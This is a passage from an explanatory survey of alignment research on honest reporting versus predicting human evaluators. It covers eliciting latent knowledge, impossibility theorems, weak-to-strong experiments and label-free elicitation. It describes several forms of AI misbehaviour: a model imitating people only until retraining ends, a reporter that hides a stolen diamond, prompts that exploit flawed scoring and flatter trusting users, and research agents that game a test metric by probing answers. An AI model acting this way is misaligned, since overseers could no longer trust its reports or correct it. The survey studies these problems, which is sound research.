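Developers will be reluctant to use imitative generalisation if an ordinary network performs better or is easier to train. Christiano acknowledged that finding a good $Z$ might be much harder than fitting a network to the data, and that training a model to predict what people would say given any $Z$ might also be harder. The result might also perform worse. Someone who has read a few pages of background may forecast worse than someone who has practised on the real record for years, and an ordinary network can train on the whole record.

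He was fairly optimistic about the engineering, because researchers usually solve concrete machine learning problems unless they are impossible. He was less sure how to get beyond human-level forecasts, which would need a much larger $Z$ and AI help in using it. The extra work could still be worthwhile where AI systems need information from a very large record to answer people's questions. $Z$ would let them go through the record once. Barnes thinks that going through it again for every question would take a ridiculous amount of computing.

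A plausible $Z$ could also mislead people, because the search looks for whatever they will rate highly, including anything that exploits their mistakes. If there are a million false candidates and people greatly overrate one in 10,000 of them, there are 100 misleading ones for the search to find. Most of these will probably lose because they predict the known cases badly. The dangerous ones fit the known cases and go wrong only on new ones, as the snow rule does, but sound more sensible than the snow rule. A vet could expose the snow rule with a single photo of a husky on grass, but nobody can check a forecast fifty years ahead that way.

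Even with a good $Z$, the model that finally answers the questions may not be trustworthy. It might imitate people during training only because that serves some other aim, and stop once it can tell that nobody will retrain it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds no strong argument that the scheme prevents this. Training on a random sample of new questions makes the questions the model gets later similar to those in training, but the two are never identical in practice. For instance, a model that can work out the date may realise that training is over.

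Barnes told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that nothing she and her colleagues had in mind "actually seems like it would work", though the general direction seemed right to her. *Notes on Learning the Prior* leaves open whether to keep working on the details or to put the effort into understanding ordinary networks.

### Experiments with rules in plain language

Part of the idea works on a small scale. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) describes a program that learns rules in English, using a prior fitted to human judgements. A language model sees a few examples and proposes up to about 100 rules. The program scores each rule by its prior and its fit to the examples, then makes predictions by weighing all the rules together rather than choosing one.

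In one task, people see some numbers that belong to a hidden category and rate whether other numbers belong to it. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. The program assumes they come at random from the numbers up to 100 that fit the rule, apart from occasional errors. There are 50 even numbers but only 7 powers of two, so "powers of two" fits the four examples about $(50/7)^4 \approx 2{,}600$ times better than "even numbers". By the same reasoning, the rule "16, 8, 2 or 64" fits $(7/4)^4 \approx 9$ times better than "powers of two", so the program should prefer "powers of two" only because people find it much more plausible.

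Ellis used eight people's ratings of which numbers belonged with which examples, without asking anyone to rate the rules themselves. A separate language model turned each rule into 384 numbers that represented its content, and Ellis adjusted the weight on each of these until the program's predictions matched the people's ratings. The program then closely predicted ratings he had held out. This suggests that developers can learn people's priors from their ordinary judgements, which is encouraging for imitative generalisation.

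A harder task used data from 1,596 people who tried to learn 112 hidden rules about coloured shapes. The program explained 81% of the variation in their answers and came within 3% of their accuracy. Fitting the prior to people was essential here, because without this step the prior depended heavily on a rule's wording and couldn't learn to depend mainly on its meaning.

The program also learned human mistakes. When the rule was "the largest shape, if it is blue", both people and the program seem to have learned "the largest blue shape". Ellis could make the program slightly more accurate than people by fitting the prior for accuracy instead, but its answers were then less like people's.

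*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) found a similar conflict in a game where players build scenes out of blocks to discover a hidden rule. It compared people with a program whose prior simply favours short rules. People averaged 5.26 correct answers out of 8. The program averaged 6.55 when it treated every rule as strict and 5.35 when it allowed exceptions. The version that allowed exceptions matched the pattern of people's successes much better, but it was less accurate because the hidden rules were strict.

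These experiments are still far from Barnes's scheme. Computer code applied the rules in both, so neither tested whether people can predict well with a $Z$ found by search. The rules were also short, and people could learn many of them unaided. Ellis is unsure whether his approach would scale to complex systems of rules.

Nobody appears to have tested imitative generalisation directly so far. In June 2026, a commenter who considered it promising but underspecified knew of no empirical work on it. The comment was about a related experiment by Biddulph and colleagues (2026), *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They improved a language model's performance by changing its written instructions rather than its weights. In each round, they showed another language model examples of the first model's answers with their scores and had it propose better instructions. As with $Z$, whatever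 the process learns has to be in the text.

The researchers used flawed scoring methods to see whether the instructions would reveal how to exploit them. In one setting, simulated users asked about mistaken or speculative beliefs, and the scoring rewarded agreement with the more trusting users. The process produced instructions to debunk a user's beliefs if the user checked advice with professionals, and to validate them if the user followed advice blindly. In all three settings, instructions that led to frequent exploitation usually described it. Models that had learned to exploit the scoring through ordinary training mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. When the researchers had a language model delete the instructions that described exploitation, exploitation fell and performance on the intended task generally improved.

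In two of the three settings, however, none of the readable instructions scored as well as ordinary training. Deleting the main description of an exploit sometimes left other phrases that still encouraged it, and people might easily have considered those phrases harmless. The experiment differs from imitative generalisation in that a model follows the instructions and human plausibility plays no part in the search. People would inspect the text only after the search, when they could remove a bad rule but would have no guarantee that the search had considered a better one.

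## Training an AI to predict the human's answer

Imitative generalisation relies on models that predict what people would say. Much ordinary AI training does too, because developers reward a model for answers that people would give or approve. An *answer-prediction proxy* is a training target that rewards a model for matching the answer a human would give rather than the true answer.

### Four versions of the human's answer

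Suppose the water company wants to know which of its pumps have cracked shafts. It has a photograph of each pump and a recording of its motor, and it plans to train a model to predict what an inspector would say. The company can choose how ambitious to make that target.

The least ambitious option is to predict what she says now, after a quick look at the photograph. The company can collect thousands of these answers, and a model that predicts them well can extend her judgement to every pump. But the model will also pass any cracked pump that she would pass.

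The company could instead train the model to predict what she would say after studying the same photograph and recording for a year. This can supply conclusions that people haven't yet worked out from the evidence they have, but it can't settle questions that the evidence leaves open. Each label would take a year to collect, so in practice the model would have to extrapolate from shorter periods of study. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider a version for language models, in which people show the model a record of a researcher starting a project and ask it to predict the record a year later. One danger they discuss is that the model may predict the output of another AI system without anyone realising.

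A third target is what the inspector would say with better evidence, such as an ultrasound scan. The company would scan some pumps and train the model to predict her verdict on the scan using only the photograph and recording. The model could then find cracks that she would miss in the photograph, but not cracks too fine for the scan to show. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this kind of predictor predicts only observations, so people can ask it what to expect if a scan shows no crack, but not what to expect if there is no crack.

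The most ambitious target is the answer she would give with AI help. An assistant might point out a faint vibration in the recording, which she could then check for herself. People with assistants could also train better assistants, which would help people train even better ones. This could make human answers much better than anyone could give alone, but it requires the assistants to be honest, which is what the developers were already trying to achieve.

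This last target is still a person's answer, which can be wrong. If the inspector would miss a crack with all the help available, a model that predicts her answer perfectly will report no crack, even if it has detected one.

### Two policies and 1,000 labels

A model with an *honest reporting policy* states what it believes, while one with a *human-predicting policy* states what the evaluator would say or approve. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls the first a "direct translator" and the second a "human simulator".

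An honest answer can be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football referee who rules a player offside because a linesman who is right 99% of the time said so. If the linesman is mistaken this time, the ruling is honest but wrong.

They also consider a model that learns to judge computer programs from an engineer's labels. Suppose she labels 1,000 programs as working or faulty and gets 950 right. The other 50 fail only on 29 February, a date she never thinks to check, so she labels them as working. If the model can recognise every fault, reporting honestly will match only 950 of her labels, while predicting her answers will match all 1,000, so training that rewards matches will favour predicting her.

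This happens only because her mistakes are predictable. If she had mislabelled 50 programs at random because she was tired, the model couldn't predict which ones, and its best guess at every label would be the true answer. Both policies would then match 950 labels. But she doesn't have to make the same mistake every time for the policies to differ. If 60 programs have the leap-day fault and she misses it in 50, a model that always predicts "working" for them will match 50 labels, and an honest one will match 10.

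If the developers remove the 50 mislabelled programs, both policies match all 950 remaining labels. Adding more programs that the engineer labels correctly won't distinguish the policies, just as more emeralds from before 2031 won't distinguish green from grue. The policies will still give different answers about a new program with a fault she would miss. The training data no longer favour either policy, so the result depends on which one training reaches more easily.

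The developers could also correct the 50 labels and keep the programs. An AI that predicts the engineer's unaided answers would then no longer fit all the labels, but one that predicts the answers she and the people who corrected her produce together would fit them perfectly.

Even a few uncorrected mistakes in the labels could lead training to favour predicting the human's answer over honest reporting. Suppose the training process initially favours honest reporting by 1,000 to 1, and the human-predicting policy gives each wrong label a probability of 0.95, while the honest policy gives it 0.05. Each wrong label then favours the human-predicting policy by a factor of 19. As with the husky rules, these factors multiply, so three mistakes are enough to overturn the initial preference. Real training follows Bayes' rule only loosely, but developers who rely on clean labels would need to find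 almost every predictable mistake, including those their own labellers can't see.

Some researchers have proposed training a model on a series of increasingly careful labels. People would answer questions after studying them for an hour, a day and a week, in the hope that the model would extend the series to the truth. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* objects that the model might instead learn to predict what people would say after a month's study. Those answers could fit the data just as well and still be wrong about some questions. Developers could mark each answer with its study time, so that the model has to reproduce the errors of every stage. But the model would then learn how answers depend on study time, and a request for the answer after a million years of study would be unlike anything in its training.

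### Which policy is easier to learn

Christiano has argued that predicting the human's answer may also be a simpler policy than reporting honestly. An AI system with a good model of the world can already predict a great deal about people, including what they say. It can therefore predict the evaluator's answer just by looking up what it expects her to say, whereas honest reporting requires rules for translating its own concepts into human language. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post about work with Christiano, explains that an honest model has to understand the question, while a human-predicting model can treat it as a string of characters that a person responds to.

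Suppose the translation rules take 10,000 bits to write down and the look-up takes 1,000. A prior that halves a policy's probability for every extra bit would favour the look-up by a factor of $2^{9000}$. Training data on which both policies are always right could not reverse that preference.

One reply is that a good model of people already includes a lot of information about what words mean, which an honest policy could reuse. According to the same post, this would very plausibly remove the disadvantage, but the post also describes two ways it could fail. The AI might represent people as networks of neurons, which would make it hard to extract the meaning of a word. Or its model of how people use language might include their mistakes, and an honest policy that reused the model would copy them.

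Christiano proposed a training method that would offset the bits needed to specify the translation rules by saving bits elsewhere in the model. The AI's world model starts without a description of people. Training then adds a description of people whose answers agree with the honest policy on a set of trusted questions. Because this requirement already determines much of how those people use words, the description needs fewer additional bits, and this reduction could be large enough to offset the bits used by the translation rules.

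The post finds many problems with the method. One variant requires agreement only on questions that the people should be able to understand. A description of people who understand nothing, or have "rocks for brains", meets this requirement automatically. If such people are simpler to describe than real ones, the requirement reveals very little about real language, and the saving disappears. The post calls this "basically fatal" to the approach.

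Penalising complexity can favour honesty if the part of the AI that answers questions has to contain its own model of the evaluator. Christiano and colleagues note that a policy that predicts the human's answer would then need a complete model of how the evaluator reasons, while an honest policy would need rules for translating only the concepts in the questions. But those rules could get longer as the AI's concepts move further from human ones, for example from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields, while the model of the evaluator would stay the same size. The penalty might therefore help with simple AI systems but do harm with more advanced ones.

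Honest reporting may also need less computation. The AI has already worked out what is happening to make its predictions, so an honest policy can reuse the result. A human-predicting policy also has to work out what a person would conclude from the evidence, which takes extra computation for each question. Developers could therefore favor honesty by rewarding fast answers. However, if the AI's model of the world has ten trillion parts, even reading off one fact might mean consulting many of them, and imitating a person's reasoning could take less computation. Christiano and colleagues found this objection less decisive than their other objections, because a well-chosen set of training questions might still give honesty a large enough advantage.

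Many machine learning researchers expect models to generalise well anyway. They think a model that becomes honest early in training will stay honest, because small adjustments are enough to keep it honest as it improves, while switching to predicting people's answers would take a larger change. The Alignment Research Center replies that a model may acquire a second, quite different way of predicting the world. Reporting honestly on what it knows in this second way would require a new set of translation rules, so predicting people's answers might be the smaller change. The model could then report honestly on what it knows in the first way and predict people's answers about the rest.

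Both sides are reasoning about what is easy for a model to learn in training, and the answer could differ between kinds of models. Experiments with trained models are therefore better evidence than either argument.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices for stopping robbers. People can't operate the devices well enough themselves, so an AI does it. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes the latest camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to them.

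Many possible plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might end with the diamond gone and a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of it. The diamond would still appear to be there in the video, but to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the screen in some way. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows in cases like this, however training has shaped it internally.

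The natural first attempt is to give the predictor a second output, the *reporter*, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train the reporter on scenes that people fully understand, such as those where a much weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would then hope that it also answers truthfully about harder scenes.

Suppose the predictor represents what is at every point in space. An honest reporter would find the diamond's position and describe it with a phrase like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". A human-predicting reporter would take the predicted video and work out what a person watching it would believe. Both would answer every question about the training scenes correctly. With the screen in front of the camera, the honest reporter would answer that the diamond is gone, while the human-predicting reporter would answer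 that it is safe. People who trusted the human-predicting reporter would keep approving plans that fool the camera.

### Three fixes and their counterexamples

To test a proposed training method, Christiano and colleagues look for a *counterexample*, a possible situation in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation doesn't have to be likely, because they want methods that will keep working however capable AI systems become. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new methods. The center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but it had objections to every main family of proposals.

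The first fix is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. One person operates the vault, tries to fool people who watch the video, and then labels the scene truthfully. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, but a viewer thinks only of 12, 17 and 90, so they notice nothing wrong. An honest reporter will get the label right, unlike one that predicts this viewer's answer.

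The counterexample is a reporter that predicts the answers of an extremely thorough viewer, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. It matches the operator's labels but will miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people some of this physics, but the reporter could then predict the better-informed people's answers. Training might also discover useful patterns with much less computation than assistants need to explain them, so that people never come to understand them all. Imitative generalisation might solve that problem, but the best model of the world it finds may contain nothing that people can recognise as a diamond.

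A second fix uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor can often calculate where the diamond is before it calculates what the camera will show, so developers could penalise reporters that wait for the later result. A counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show an untouched diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, the predictor can calculate that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will take it. A reporter will therefore be faster than an honest one if it answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is, but it will be wrong if he steals the diamond.

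The third fix, which won a prize in the contest, compares nearly identical thefts. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the video no longer shows it being raised. An honest reporter will give almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but one that predicts the human's answer will switch abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

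This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the list, but it can change whether the list describes the diamond as safe or stolen. An honest reporter's answers would then change sharply too, so the penalty might be larger for it than for a reporter that predicts the human's answer.

Another post from the Alignment Research Center discusses having an AI help people design extra sensors or experiments that would reveal tampering, and gives counterexamples to that too. Christiano and colleagues still expected that a practical attempt would use many of these ideas. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a method could work in every case.

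### The 2026 impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues model the problem mathematically, using a diagram of variables and the causal links between them. An AI system, which they call an agent, observes some of the variables and answers a question about another. It gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator can be a person or any other checking procedure. An answer is honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable, and an agent is honest only if all its answers are. A *robustly capable* agent gets the highest expected reward available under every possible distribution shift.

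Their first theorem is that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. An evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, on some training question, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given what the agent can observe. For example, the engineer passes 50 of the 60 programs with the leap-day fault, so an agent that recognises the fault expects a reward of 5/6 if it answers "working" and 1/6 if it answers "faulty". An agent that always gets the highest expected reward has to answer "working", which it believes to be false.

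The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. It also assumes that the training process is *indifferent* between all the agents that get the highest reward in training, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Training may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. In the proof, as with the 950 correct labels, both agents earn the highest reward on every training question because the evaluator's verdict is always true, but they give different answers when the evaluator makes mistakes.

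The first theorem assumes the agent performs perfectly. In the original example, an honest model matches 95% of the engineer's labels, so an agent that falls slightly short of the best possible score could still be honest. No real system is optimal under every possible shift, and the theorem doesn't show how quickly the pressure towards simulation grows as systems improve. The theorem also counts an agent as dishonest if it gives a single dishonest answer. If the evaluator makes a learnable mistake on one question in a million, an agent that simulates her can be honest about all the others.

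Two of the other assumptions probably make honesty easier to achieve than it would be in practice. The first is that the agent and the developers share the same concepts and language, so nobody has to find the diamond in an unfamiliar model of the world. The second is that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, an assumption Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic.

The second theorem applies only to indifferent training processes, although Friedl and colleagues write more broadly in their abstract that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can produce an honest agent with certainty. A process that rewards only behaviour could still reach honesty more easily, perhaps because it favours fast computation. The penalties in the ELK report are meant to create such a preference. But developers couldn't tell from correct answers to the training questions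 whether the preference exists and is strong enough. They would need evidence about the training process, the model's internal calculations or its behaviour on questions where the two policies differ.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows that honesty is not guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely. Its conclusion would hold whether one training run in a billion produced a simulator or almost every run did. The ELK counterexamples have the same limitation, because they describe what could happen without estimating how often it would. How small the chance needs to be depends on how the model is used. Developers often train one model and give it to millions of people, so if that model simulates its evaluators, all of those people will get the same wrong answers.

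## Experiments on whether AIs copy their supervisors' errors

The theorems and counterexamples show that training can produce a model that predicts its evaluator's answers. Researchers need experiments to find out how often this happens. These are awkward to design because such a model differs from one that answers truthfully only on questions the evaluator gets wrong, and researchers can only score a model on questions whose answers are known.

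In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Paul Christiano suggested that experimenters choose questions whose answers they know, but hide some of the answers from whoever supervises the training. The supervisor is then in the position of people overseeing a more capable system, while the experimenters can still check whether the model told the truth.

His example is a language model that has learned to predict English and French text. People who speak no French want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar against a textbook and its answers about word meanings against a dictionary, but they can't check its answers about tone. So they train it only on grammar and meanings, and bilingual speakers then judge its answers about tone. The model already uses tone to predict the next word of a French text, and the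 experiment tests whether its answers will also reflect what it has learned about tone.

Christiano guessed that this would fail unless the supervisors also rewarded plausible answers about tone. Someone who speaks no French can still tell that a translation of one word doesn't answer a question about the writer's mood. Rewarding plausibility rules out such answers, but the model could still either tell the truth or make up something convincing. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. A reader commenting on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the chance of a negative result above 80%, because a model could be coherent and still be arbitrarily wrong. Christiano replied that every extra check removes more of the wrong ways to answer, and that telling the truth might be the easiest remaining way for the model to learn.

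He also had doubts about the example, because honest answers about French resemble text the model has already seen, while honest answers about facts no human knows won't. And he didn't expect models like GPT-3 to adopt a human-predicting policy yet, so any failures would probably have more ordinary causes.

### Small models as supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small AI model. The team, at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much training computation as the smallest. The experiment had three steps:

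1. They trained a small model, the *supervisor*, on correct answers and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a large model, the *student*, on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. Its score is the *ceiling*.

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* occurs when the student does better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measured it by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

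$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

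The students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in a chess puzzle | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size |
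| Predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The last task is the most relevant to how developers train AI assistants, and its results were the worst. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for systems much more capable than people.

The researchers could improve the results on each task, but no single method worked on all of them. For language questions, they rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the student leans towards "true". Ordinary training moves the student towards 30%. For the largest students, the new method rounded the student's answer to 0 or 1, then set a target that was one quarter the supervisor's label and three quarters the rounded answer. Here the target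 is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so training strengthens the student's disagreement. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The rounding always counted exactly half of the student's answers as "true", which made sense only because the researchers had balanced the data.

Having each model in a chain supervise a slightly larger one helped in chess, but it helped only a little with language questions and not at all with preferences.

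### How many errors the students copied

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor and still copy many of its mistakes. In the earlier example, the supervisor gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Suppose the student agrees with it on 55 of those 60 and copies 20 of its 40 mistakes. The student answers the other 20 of those 40 questions correctly, so it gets 55 + 20 = 75 right. The two models also agree on 75 questions, more than the supervisor got right, so some of their agreement must be on wrong answers. Burns and colleagues consistently found high agreement of this kind after ordinary training.

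Copying also got worse as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through all the training examples once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but the researchers could identify that moment only by using the correct answers, so an overseer without those answers would not know when to stop.

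Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but it may only mean that large language models are bad at predicting small ones. Their earlier training didn't teach them what a small model would get wrong, but it did include an enormous amount of text written by people, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues named this as a major difference between their experiment and the problem they wanted to solve.

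The researchers therefore tested supervisors whose errors were easier or harder to predict. In one test, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used some of the same features as the student, so the student could reproduce all its mistakes and barely improved on it. When the labels instead contained the same number of random errors, the student was much more accurate than its labels because the errors had no pattern to learn, just as a model can't learn which programs a tired engineer will mislabel.

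The most extreme test added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's verdict, so that the student could copy it without predicting anything. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Rewarding confidence raised it to only 0.046, compared with around 0.8 on the original questions. This is a worst case, because a real evaluator's verdict won't be printed in the question. But it shows that the students' success depended on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to copy, and an AI that is very good at predicting people may be able to copy their mistakes easily.

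The students may also have had an unfair advantage because their training data already contained answers to questions like those in the tests. Burns and colleagues checked this with two image models that had never seen a label, training them on labels from an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The models reached 60.7% and 64.2%, closing 58% and 42% of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and their own ceilings. So a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen human answers, although the pictures still showed things that people can easily name.

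### Explanations and later attempts

Researchers have since offered several explanations for why a student can outperform the model that labelled its examples. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by training on a supervisor that is right only 70% of the time. It suggests that the two models have learned different things, and examines this with 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the original language tasks. If so, a model that learned from human writing and shares human misconceptions would have less to add to human labels.

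A mathematical analysis, *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that a student model can outperform its supervisor if its earlier training gave it features that suit the task better than the supervisor's do. Other theories credit the student's greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely it fits the labels, or stopping its training early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines the role of the number of examples the supervisor labels. It uses a simplified case without any of these other factors, in which both models are of the same kind and the student trains to the end. These explanations can all be true in different settings. Until researchers know which one applies to large models, they can't say whether the student would still outperform its supervisor if the labels came from a person instead of a small model.

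Smaller open models have also given weaker results than those on the language tasks in the original study. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise one with 4 billion in judging chatbot replies. Two of the researchers, who work at Anthropic, spent a week tuning four earlier methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five days and about $18,000, the agents' best method reached 0.97.

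This is much less impressive than it sounds, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Every score depended on the correct answers, so the agents were choosing methods by how well those methods did on the test itself, as in the earlier case of picking the best of a million rules. Some went further by training many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting points and keeping the luckiest. They also worked out individual answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

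The best method also worked on different datasets of mathematics and programming questions, while another worked on mathematics but not on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model knew. People supervising a system on questions they can't answer couldn't use PGR to guide a search for methods like these, because calculating it requires the correct answers.

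### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Supervisors could avoid teaching their mistakes by training the model only on questions whose answers they are sure about. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* occurs when training on easy questions improves a model's answers to harder ones. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues reported that language models trained on easy questions often answered hard questions almost as well as models trained on hard questions.

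Burns and colleagues had found a less favourable result in chess. They used puzzles from a site that rates difficulty by how well people do on them. They trained models only on puzzles below a cut-off between 800 and 1,300 and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or more. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training ones, but on the hardest they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language questions, large models often did well after training on easy examples, though including harder ones generally helped.

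These labels are correct, so the model has no errors to copy. But like the engineer's 950 correct labels, they don't favour honest reporting over predicting a person's answer. The tests can't fully distinguish the two policies either. A question that is hard for a schoolchild may be easy for a professor, so a model could pass by predicting what the professor would say. Such a model would fail on questions that professors get wrong.

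Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for conditions under which such methods fail. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity rather than its answers, on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used the probe on harder tasks and compared it with methods that use no labels.

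One task was to judge whether public statements were factually correct. Almost every method, including the probe trained on easy statements, gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The model apparently represented politics more prominently than truth, and the probe's training examples, which were about numbers, did not separate the two. The probe did better at recognising malicious computer commands. It ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 67% of the time with the 8-billion version, against 50% for guessing.

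### Models trained to make errors on cue

Models that represent the correct answer internally but output a wrong one are useful for testing ways to recover the correct answer. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained such models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. A probe trained on prompts without the name usually still gave the correct answer when the name appeared and the model's output was wrong. This worked fairly well even on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

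Burns and colleagues found a related effect in their student models. A probe trained on correct answers was right 72% of the time when applied to the original large model's internal activity. After the researchers trained the large model on the small supervisor's flawed labels, a new probe trained the same way was right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than the student itself. Training on flawed labels had therefore made correct answers easier to extract from the model's internal activity, even though the model didn't always give them. The probes required correct answers for training, which an overseer might have for easy questions but not for the ones that matter most.

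Reading internal activity may not always be necessary. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make models honest in a range of test settings where they state things they believe to be false. Prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception worked best.

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew where the false answers were. Mallen's models made a fixed kind of error that was always marked by the same name, but people's errors have no such marker. A model that has learned to predict a human evaluator also has no "Alice" context in which it reports what the evaluator missed, unless someone caught those mistakes during training.

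### Labels without a supervisor

Some methods don't use a supervisor's answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one called *internal coherence maximization*. The researchers give a model a set of claims and search for the true or false labels that fit together best according to the model. The labels have to be logically consistent, so two different answers to the same sum can't both be labeled true. They also have to be *mutually predictable*, which means the model can predict each label well from the others. According to Canavan and colleagues, models trained on these labels can match models trained on correct labels, at least with small training sets.

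A set of labels can be coherent and still track something other than the intended property. Labels for "true" are easy to predict from one another, but so are labels for "what most people believe", and labels for "what a conservative would say" might be too. The search tends to find whichever pattern the model represents most prominently. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* showed this limit by asking a model which of two poems was better, where the intended answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun. The model could not have known about this preference, and the method did no better than guessing.

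Maths problems and common exam questions are a weak test of such methods because people can answer them too. The same paper therefore also uses the task of judging which of two blog posts a man wrote, on which models far outperform people. The experimenters know who wrote each post, and any mistakes human judges made would be the mistakes of people dealing with a system more capable than they are.

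Canavan and colleagues used two versions of Llama 3.1 to test an older family of label-free methods, and a method related to coherence maximization that needs less compute, under conditions meant to be more realistic. In one test, the model had to choose which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers think a character's opinion has a larger effect because it is more prominent to the model. If so, the label-free methods are weakest with very able models, where the human-predicting policy is strongest, because those models are likely to represent people's opinions prominently.

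Label-free methods also had trouble when nearly all the examples were of one kind, as they will be for anyone searching for rare sabotage. When 99% or 100% of the commands in the training set were safe, none of the methods ranked safe commands above malicious ones more than 75% of the time. When the researchers mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

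Combining label-free methods with easy labelled examples, or averaging many probes, helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues didn't test the weak-to-strong methods described above or methods that retrain the whole model. They warn that failures in real use may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods only when they had no correct answers to compare with.

### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

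Another approach keeps the flawed feedback but tells the model how it is flawed. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training example. When using the trained model, they describe a better evaluator than any in training and hope that the model will give the answers such an evaluator would reward. Like the proposal to mark each human answer with the time spent on it, this approach depends on the model extending a pattern beyond its training.

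They tested the method on one-digit addition, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. A user states the answer to a sum, such as "3 + 4 = 8", and the model has to say whether it is correct. If the user is wrong, the model earns a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing, where $s$ represents how easily flattery sways the evaluator. False agreement therefore earns a higher reward than the truth only when $s$ is above 1. In training, $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated its value. After training, the researchers set the stated value to zero, which described an evaluator who gives nothing for false agreement.

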